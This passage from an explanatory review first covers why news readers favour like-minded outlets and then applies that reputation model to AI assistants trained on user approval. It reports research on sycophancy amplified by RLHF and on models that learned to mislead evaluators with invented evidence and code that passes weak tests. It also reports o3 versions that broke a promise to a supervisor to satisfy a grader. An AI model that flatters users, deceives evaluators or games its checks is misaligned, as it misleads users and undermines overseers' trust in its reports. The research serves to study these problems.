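Perceived accuracy explains some of this pattern, as the reputation model predicts. Trump voters rated the newsletter hardly any less accurate for leaning right, so they had little reason to avoid it. In the two groups that faced unwelcome slant, sign-ups fell by about 9.5 points for each standard deviation drop in perceived accuracy. At that rate, accuracy alone would predict a fall of 1.6 points among Trump voters who learned of slant to the right, which is well within the margin of error of the actual result. Among Biden voters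 who learned of slant to the left, it would predict a fall of 6.9 points, much more than the actual 2.6. The behavior of those Biden voters is therefore the clearest sign in the table of a taste for confirmation.

To weigh the two motives, Chopra and colleagues estimate a model in which a reader's interest in the newsletter is

ū + αs + βb,

plus a random term. Here s is how accurate she thinks the newsletter is, b is how far she thinks it leans her way, and both are in standard deviations. The estimates are α = 0.241 and β = 0.345, so accuracy gets a weight of 0.241/(0.241 + 0.345) ≈ 0.41. The margin of error is wide enough to include equal weights.

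By these estimates, slant to the left changes a Biden voter's interest by −0.17 through the accuracy motive and +0.11 through the confirmation motive, so the two effects nearly cancel. Slant to the right lowers her interest through both motives, by 0.22 and 0.29 respectively. Among Biden voters without a college degree, confirmation explained almost all of the demand, while graduates gave the two motives more equal weight. The researchers had not planned this comparison by education in advance.

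Readers may also want a like-minded editor to select the facts most useful to them, even if they do not want their beliefs confirmed. Chopra and colleagues asked another 388 people why the Herald had reported as it did. Of those who learned of a slanted article, 54 percent mentioned political bias and only 2 percent mentioned anything like selecting useful facts. But people may not be aware of all their motives, and the researchers do not completely rule out that readers want an editor to do this.

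The weight of 0.41 comes from a free newsletter about economic policy, and mistakes about economic policy do a reader very little harm. Participants still cared about accuracy, so the weight might well be higher for news they needed to make a decision.

### Hiding the outlet's name

Gallup and the Knight Foundation built a news website, NewsLens, to find out how much readers' opinions of an article depend on knowing who published it. From July to November 2020, 1,550 users could choose from about 100 articles a day from 11 outlets. The site showed some users the outlet's name and removed it for others, even from the text of the article. Users rated the articles from one to five stars.

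| Average rating by partisan users | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets on their own side | 4.20 | 4.14 |
| Outlets on the other side | 2.83 | 3.63 |
| Gap (from unrounded ratings) | 1.37 | 0.51 |

Knowing the outlet's name accounts for 0.86 stars of the 1.37-star gap, or about 63 percent. Almost all of this effect came from lower ratings for the other side's outlets. Among Democrats, the gap was 1.58 stars with names and 0.67 without. Among Republicans, it was 0.44 with names and 0.08 without, and the 0.08 gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Users volunteered through an open online campaign, so they may not represent other readers. An earlier version of the experiment, in 2017, drew participants from Gallup's regular panel. Showing names again widened the gap, from 1.04 to 2.41 stars among Democrats and from 0.53 to 1.56 among Republicans.

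The effect of outlet names could reflect reasonable distrust as well as prejudice. A reader who has learned that an outlet is unreliable should give its articles less credit, because she cannot check most of what they contain. The experiment shows that readers rely heavily on an outlet's reputation, but not how the outlet earned it. The gap of 0.51 stars that remains when readers do not know the source is also ambiguous, because they may infer quality from agreement or simply enjoy it.

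Some evidence points to prejudice. The Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers*, a summary of Gallup's earlier research, reports that people who most distrust the news media tend to be the most biased raters. However, Cambridge Core's *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* describes an experiment that attributed true or false news to CNN, Fox News or no source, in which participants did not judge the article blindly by its source, whatever their politics.

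People's choices of what to open on NewsLens differed much less than their ratings did. When outlet names were visible, 36% of the articles partisan users opened came from their own side's outlets, 33% from neutral ones and 31% from the other side's. In the reputation model, an outlet loses business when readers think it is less accurate. The link between perceived accuracy and readership was weak here, perhaps because the articles were free and people sometimes want to know what their opponents are reading.

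### Like-minded choices without a motive

People may also choose like-minded sources because they misjudge which source would be more useful. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources*, tested this with 344 people who had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn and could consult one of two computerised advisers. Participants knew the proportions of each colour in the urn and exactly how each adviser was biased, so they didn't need to infer an adviser's quality. They also had no reason to prefer either colour.

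In this example, the likelier colour, R, has a probability of 0.75, and the other colour is L. In some rounds, the advisers could give false reports. The adviser that leaned toward R always reported R correctly but reported L correctly only 70 percent of the time, and the other did the reverse. In other rounds, the advisers never lied but sometimes stayed silent. The adviser that leaned toward R revealed the colour 70 percent of the time when it was R but only 30 percent of the time when it was L, and the other did the reverse. The table shows how often someone who makes the best use of each adviser will guess correctly, compared with 75 percent without advice.

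| Kind of bias | Adviser that leans toward R | Adviser that leans toward L |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| Silence | 82.5% | 92.5% |

A like-minded adviser is better when advisers may lie, because it errs only when the less likely colour is true. If advisers may instead stay silent, the opposing one is better, because someone who would guess R anyway mainly needs to hear about L, and the opposing adviser is more likely to tell her.

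Participants chose the better adviser 64 percent of the time when advisers could lie and 52 percent of the time, barely more than chance, when advisers could stay silent. They chose correctly 89 percent of the time in control rounds, where both advisers leaned the same way and one was plainly more informative. As many people consistently chose the like-minded adviser as consistently chose the better one, and about half as many always chose the opposing adviser. Many described their rule as a good strategy, and people who scored lower on reasoning tests were more likely to use a mistaken rule.

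Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found another rule of thumb in a similar experiment. People tended to consult the more reliable of two biased sources even when their prior beliefs made the other one more informative.

Choosing like-minded sources does not prove that readers want confirmation, even when they know exactly how each source is biased. They may wrongly believe that those sources are more informative. This mistake is probably common with real news, because much of its slant comes from what outlets leave out. A reader who supports the government, for example, would often learn more from an opposition newspaper that reports scandals quickly, as long as it does not invent them.

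### Which cause matters where

No experiment has yet measured how much inference and motive each contribute to readers' everyday choices, but the two can be compared roughly. If one of Thaler's subjects had been 65 percent sure that the answer lay on her party's side of some figure, and thought the two sources equally likely, Bayes' rule alone would have produced a 30-point gap in trust. His subjects showed a 9-point gap when Bayes' rule predicted none. The 30-point gap is so large because Fake News is always wrong. With the less extreme sources of the running example, the same prior produces a gap of only about 8 points. Inference should therefore matter most where readers have firm opinions and suspect that some sources are very bad, as many do in politics.

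Charness and colleagues expect motives and reputation to matter less in financial or medical advice than in politics, so they consider simple mistakes a more likely cause of confirmation-seeking in those areas. This seems right about political motives but doubtful about reputation. A patient who cannot tell whether a treatment worked has to judge her doctor partly by whether the advice sounds plausible, as a reader judges a newspaper.

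The causes call for different remedies. If readers infer quality from agreement, learning the truth more often will improve their judgment. Until then, Druckman and McGrath argue, a communicator has to offer evidence that the audience already finds credible, which may not be scientific. They suggest encouraging people who are defending a conclusion to care about accuracy. If people are protecting their values, a communicator can present the facts in a way that does not threaten those values. In one study they cite, people who favoured free markets found the evidence on climate change more credible after reading about market-based solutions.

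Disclosing each source's slant is not enough to help people who simply choose badly, because participants in the urn experiment knew the slant precisely and some still made poor choices. Such people would also need to learn when an opposing source is more useful.

Chopra and colleagues report from earlier work that adding fact-checking to a news service does not necessarily reduce political segregation among readers, even though it should attract those who want accuracy. They also warn that competition may increase slant if readers want confirmation, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. If readers value accuracy and confirmation about equally, a new outlet could either expose its rivals' errors or win over the readers on one political side. A regulator could not predict which would happen from the number of outlets alone.

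## AI assistants trained and chosen by user approval

Someone who asks an AI assistant whether a tax cut raised employment is no better able to check the answer than a newspaper reader is. She may still rate the answer or use it to decide whether to use the assistant again. Developers train assistants partly on such ratings and earn money from continued use, so an assistant may come to slant its answers toward users' beliefs for much the same reason that a newspaper does.

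### How well the model fits an assistant

| Reputation model | AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Reader's prior, θ | The view the user states or implies |
| Signal accuracy, π | How often the assistant's own best answer is right |
| Report | The answer |
| Slant, σ | How often the assistant drops its own best answer for the one the user expects |
| Profit from reputation | High ratings during training, and continued use |
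| Feedback, μ | The chance that someone checks the answer before rewarding it |

If these models apply to AI assistants, sycophancy should be worst where users have firm views, the assistant has poor information and nobody learns the truth. But in several ways, the models fit assistants only loosely.

In the model, a newspaper works out which report will help its reputation. An assistant can come to favor highly rated kinds of answer without such reasoning, because training makes them more common. It may pick up a habit of agreeing and keep it even with users who would prefer to be corrected.

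User ratings also differ from reputation in the model, where a reader's opinion of a source is the probability they assign to its being high-quality. Users may give a thumbs-up because an answer is friendly or long, or because they enjoy being told they are right. The reputation argument explains only the part of their approval that comes from judging an answer by its plausibility.

Newspapers know only roughly what their readers believe, but users often tell an assistant what they think. This makes slanting easier, but the user's opinion is also evidence, so changing an answer to match it is not always sycophancy. Suppose the assistant starts with no opinion and receives the signal l, which is right 70 percent of the time. The user thinks R is true, and users like her are right 65 percent of the time, independently of the signal. The assistant should then raise its probability of R from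 0.30 to 0.44 and still answer L. If such users are right 80 percent of the time, the probability should rise to 0.63 and the assistant should answer R.

AI users may differ from news readers most in what they expect. In the equilibrium without feedback, slant stops at 0.20 because readers know about it and begin to treat unexpected reports as a sign of quality. If raters instead assume that every answer is honest, they always rate an answer of r above an answer of l (0.33 against 0.25), and slant rises to 1. With feedback, the result is then either honesty or complete slant. Under the earlier assumptions about feedback, rewards favour honesty if raters learn the truth at least 34 percent of the time. If they learn it only 20 percent of the time, rewards favour complete slant, whereas slant is 0.095 at that rate when readers know about it.

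### How training turns ratings into behaviour

Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model is trained to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted rewards more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage.

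Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the last step does when a user has a false belief. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose that all answers agreeing with the user have the same reward, and that all corrections have a reward lower by d. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd).

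The usual reward model sets d equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If they prefer it 55 percent of the time, those odds are 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22, and d is about 0.20. The table shows how often the trained model would agree with the false belief.

| Strength of training, β | If the starting model agrees 20% of the time | If it agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
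| 1 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |

A slight lean among raters can become a strong lean in the assistant. The raters' lean matters less if the starting model already gives the true answer a high probability, because the model then produces few answers that match the lean for training to reinforce.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without training making the assistant agree more. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth, where the error is blatant, they prefer the correction 95 percent of the time. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is then −0.11, so corrections receive higher reward on average and mild training reduces agreement.

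Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the best-scoring of several answers was picked, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and rarer on the others. Preference training therefore favours correct answers on most questions, but its overall effect depends on how strongly it favours correction on some prompts and agreement on others. In the one comparison they report, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

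Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would prevent the increase. It is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, equal to d in the example above. To apply it, a developer would have to know which beliefs are false and recognise even implied agreement. Training against an unreliable detector of such agreement could teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses.

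### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of whether ratings favour agreement. It begins by showing that five assistants were sycophantic. A user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by as much as 27 percent, and one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when challenged.

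They then used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the agreeing answer 45 percent of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves,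 so they had less reason to enjoy the agreement. Their mistakes look more like an inability to recognise the truth, as the reputation argument assumes.

More recent work finds a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the preferred answers in three sets of human preferences agreed with the user more or less than the alternatives did. The table shows the share of preferred answers that agreed more minus the share that agreed less, in percentage points.

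| Claims in the user's message | Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement is harmless, because it applies when the user is right. A rater who knew something about the subject and wanted only the truth would also prefer agreement in those cases. But a reward model trained on these choices may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

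The figure of +23.4 for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own prompts, is more worrying. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that ratings favour agreement more when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, since a person who holds a false belief will think a correction is wrong. This is the reputation argument applied to a single rater. The figures for invalid moral claims fit the conjecture, but the overall figures do not, because HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers rated answers as if they had written the requests, has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena. The three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them cannot establish whether the conjecture is correct.

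Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the criteria for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained a small model on criteria that emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the emphasised versions and 36.9 percent with the suppressed ones. Among 20 values chosen at random, the emphasised version produced more wrongful agreement for some values and less for others.

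### Approval without correctness

An assistant can also win approval by making wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The table compares the models before and after RLHF.

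| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general user preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more accurate. On the passages, they learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

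The evaluators had not told the models their own beliefs, so this is not slant toward a prior. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the source can only report r or l and cannot make a false report more believable. An assistant can also give reasons for its answer, so it can influence the reader's judgment of plausibility as well as respond to it. These experiments used small models that are now old, and the evaluators were short of time, but many people who rate an assistant's answers spend even less time on them.

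### Agreement that does not come from ratings

If ratings were the only cause of sycophancy, models would not be sycophantic before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that a particular answer was right.

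Every base model already shifted toward the claimed answer, and shifted more for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. Some of this shift was not deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Models may have learned from ordinary text that people tend to mention correct answers and that experts are more reliable than strangers.

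When a user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. All the later versions gave up correct answers more often. If the user also named another answer, the later versions switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had got right. When the same suggestion came before the question, they followed it only 12 to 52 percent of the time.

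In most of the finished assistants, confidence in the first answer did little to keep the model from changing it once the user named an alternative. A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would give up its least certain answers first, so this pattern looks more like compliance than learning.

Even this compliance does not come only from preference training, since it appeared after the models had trained on example answers but before they had trained on preferences. Preference training then increased it in one family of models and reduced it in another. These models were all fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so larger assistants may behave differently. But the results suggest that better ratings alone would not remove all sycophancy.

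### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of reliance on user approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

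Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before OpenAI released it. The company went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different people. These tests could not expose the problem because they measured the same thing that the new reward had encouraged. The testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but not to look for sycophancy.

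In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. It also promised more safeguards for honesty, a principle in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

The episode fits the reputation argument, since the company gave more weight to ratings from people who mostly could not check the answers. But it does not show whether users thought agreeable answers were more accurate or just enjoyed them. Much of what went wrong also had little to do with facts, since encouraging someone's anger is harmful even if every statement is true.

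### Models that side with the grader

Training usually rewards whatever a grader approves, and the grader need not be the user. It can be another AI model or a program that tests computer code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model learns to follow its grader when the grader rewards something different from what other people want.

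The researchers, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed only to improve ability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

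| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tasks, later versions also tended to follow the grader's style preferences more often when these conflicted with those of users or developers.

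The late version behaved differently depending on what it had learned about its judge, and often wrote about the conflict in its reasoning. The strategic source in the reputation model therefore describes some AI systems better than it first seems to. When users and the grader disagreed, the later versions sided more with the grader, so the result does not mean that more training makes models flatter users. Such a model would be sycophantic if it believed its grader rewarded user approval, but might bluntly correct users if it believed the grader rewarded accuracy. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary conversation the same model may rely on habits that please users, and that it may think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

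### Personalisation

A single assistant that knows what each user believes can produce the same result as a segmented equilibrium, so users don't need to choose chatbots by political slant the way many people choose news outlets.

Suppose half of an assistant's users have a prior of 0.65 and half have a prior of 0.35. A newspaper with this audience would gain nothing from slant, but an assistant that can tell the two groups apart can slant by 0.20 toward each. Two users from opposite groups who ask the same question will then get different answers about one time in five, because the signal always contradicts what one of them expects. A newspaper's critics can read what it tells its supporters, but an assistant's users do not normally see other people's conversations.

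*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how personalisation affects sycophancy. In the study, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from these conversations, and measured how often the models found no fault with the person asking.

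A short profile of the user, like those that assistants keep in memory, increased agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but that model became more agreeable when given the full conversations. Neither the profile nor the conversations had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

The students also rated two models' explanations of political topics. The explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when the model could infer them from the conversations. One model inferred them at least fairly accurately for 45 percent of students, and the other for 71 percent. Slant toward the reader's prior beliefs would produce this pattern, but an explanation can also reflect someone's politics by covering what interests her, without misstating anything.

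Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users, on questions where they had decided in advance whether agreement was appropriate. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised wrongful agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. Someone else's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced wrongful agreement, but a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 percentage points, even when it came from a different person. So models respond partly to the user's views and partly to the social tone of a conversation. Jain and colleagues likewise found that conversations containing nothing about the user made some models more agreeable.

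Rates of wrongful agreement varied much more between models than between conditions. Without any personal information, they ranged from 0.2 percent to 48 percent. Adding a profile raised the rate by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. Personalisation therefore doesn't have to produce much sycophancy, at least on a test of this kind. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that Jain and colleagues suggest, among other measures, teaching models to pick out which remembered details are relevant and letting users control personalisation during long conversations.

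### Rewarding answers for being right

One possible remedy, based on the reputation model, is to make the truth more likely to come out before the reward is given. Developers can do this in training by using tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests or proofs that software can verify. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward still favours agreement with a false belief, the checker must be faulty.

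Wen and colleagues rewarded some of their models for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less than it did for models trained on imitations of human judgment. On questions about a passage, their explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Being left unsure is less pleasant for users, but safer than confidently approving a wrong answer.

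An incomplete check can be little better than none. Wen and colleagues' other programming models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In one case, a program written after this training passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 percent for the program written before it. Yet the newer program passed every test the evaluator thought of, while the older one failed the first. Højmark and colleagues' results also show that training may teach a model to satisfy the checker itself, which helps users only as far as the checker rewards what they want.

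An assistant may also behave differently on questions that nobody can check. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a source does not know whether readers will discover the truth about a particular story, so even occasional checks make it more honest generally. But a language model can easily tell a mathematics problem from a request for marriage advice. If its training checks only the mathematics, it could learn to be accurate there and agreeable elsewhere. Whether honesty carries over from one to the other depends on how language models generalise, which the reputation model does not cover.

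This makes it hard to say whether sycophancy is lower where answers are checkable. It does still occur there. Assistants abandoned correct answers in Yao and colleagues' tests, which used exam questions with known answers, and in Sharma and colleagues' tests, which included mathematics problems. But whether an answer can be checked makes no difference unless the reward depends on the check. A better test would train the same model with and without checked rewards, then compare the two versions' sycophancy on checkable and uncheckable questions. Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it measured how often people approved wrong answers, not how often the model agreed with a user's mistake.

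The outcome of personal advice may take months to appear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that immediate approval is a good guide when a user can see at once whether code works or an explanation is clear, but a poor one for relationships and hard decisions. They want developers to offer an optional mode trained and tested on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress toward a goal. These outcomes are rarer and noisier than ratings, and it is hard to tell which of many answers contributed to them. In the model, such late feedback helps only if developers hold back part of the reward until it arrives.

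Developers can more easily test for correctness before release and refuse to let good user ratings outweigh a bad result. The test must include users who are right, or a model could pass by contradicting everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as sycophancy only where the user's claim needed correcting. Yao and colleagues add that a model may resist a user's mistakes because it is more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, and so may also resist valid corrections. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only during that test. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

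### Competing providers

Users could also protect themselves by choosing among assistants. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition can serve a user well even if no provider shares her aims. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims is close to hers.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults assistants from rival drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each company values a prescription at its benefit to the patient, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes the company's own drug. Averaging the two companies' valuations with equal weight gives each drug a bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would. They show that in such a case, if she works out how useful each assistant would be to her and uses only the best one, competition gives her nearly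 as good a result as an assistant that fully shared her aims.

Sycophancy breaks this condition if every provider benefits from telling users what they already believe. The drug companies' biases cancel because they point in different directions, but averaging the providers' aims would not remove a bias they all share. Users must also be able to judge how useful each assistant is, because if they choose by how plausible the answers seem, providers will compete on plausibility. Providers in this model, unlike Gentzkow and Shapiro's sources, can commit to how their assistants will behave, and users know what they have committed to.

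In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) model businesses that buy answers from AI developers, check them and resell them. Users cannot see how carefully a business checks, but they notice any false answer and then leave for good. A business that places no value on future sales does no checking, but one that values them enough does check, and checks more carefully as the share of users who badly need accuracy rises. In the paper's numerical example, once these users make up more than about a quarter of the market, businesses also switch to a more expensive AI model, which lowers the rate of false answers before checking from 20 percent to 13 percent.

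Iyidogan and Ozkes expect law and medicine to get more reliable services for this reason. This would be true of errors that clients discover, such as a citation to a nonexistent court case. But if users noticed only one false answer in ten, a careless company would lose only about a tenth as much future business as if they noticed every one. Patients are least likely to notice an error that confirms their own diagnosis, so the threat of losing customers does the least to deter sycophantic answers.

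## What users of AI assistants reward and how agreement changes their beliefs

If users reward agreement, training assistants on their ratings and competing for their business will both favour sycophancy. Several experiments have tested whether users do reward it, by giving people more and less agreeable versions of an assistant and asking what they thought of them. Most also measured the conversations' effect on people's opinions, since an assistant that pleased its users without misleading them would do little harm.

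### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time, on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions. The table shows how ratings differed between people who were affirmed and people who were criticised.

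| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the assistant's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The figures for imagined conflicts come from the first of the two experiments, and the second gave similar results. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read affirmation.

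In these experiments, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The second chatbot would have condemned even a user who had done nothing wrong. The real conflicts were ambiguous and nobody established who was at fault, so some people may have been right to distrust the critical chatbot. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because people often took neutral replies as approval.

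*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs, and they chose to talk to the sycophantic ones.

### Putting accuracy first

It is fairer to compare an agreeable assistant with one that disagrees only when it has a reason to. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. Another was instructed to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence. The other two had mild and strong instructions to please the user.

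In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the default, 44.7 percent for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. All four scored between 53 and 54 percent on general knowledge questions without pressure, so the instructions had mainly changed how readily the model gave way.

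Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the statement "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM" on a five-point scale. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.73 and the default 4.26, a difference of 0.52 after adjustment. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The default and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly on any of these ratings.

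The policy questions had no correct answers, and participants did not know about the automated test, so their preference for the less accurate assistant does not show that they preferred it because it was less accurate. They could see that the accuracy-first version challenged them, but not what they gained from it. In a separate study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

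### A sycophantic assistant that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied choices instead of opinions. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much of three dollars to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. For some decisions they then talked with a chatbot for about three minutes before making a final choice, and for others they went straight to the final choice.

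The default chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that favoured the user's leaning than one that did not, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised in an average conversation were on the user's side. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each side moving roughly 0.11 toward the other. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent had expected the gap to widen.

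A second version had an extra instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of considerations on the user's side rose to 77 percent, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as without any chatbot. Participants rated this version slightly lower than the default, by 0.07 points out of five for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny compared with replacing the older GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, which raised usefulness by 0.18 points. But if users wanted as much agreement as possible, all three measures should have gone up.

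### Different comparisons

Most of the apparent conflict between these results disappears once one looks at what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | More agreeable version | Less agreeable version | Which users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Says the user was right | Says the user was wrong | More agreeable |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validates the user's politics | Challenges the user's politics | More agreeable |
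| Naveed and Fain | Default | Puts accuracy first | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Instructed to please | Default | No clear preference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Builds confidence in the user's leaning | Default | Less agreeable, by a little |

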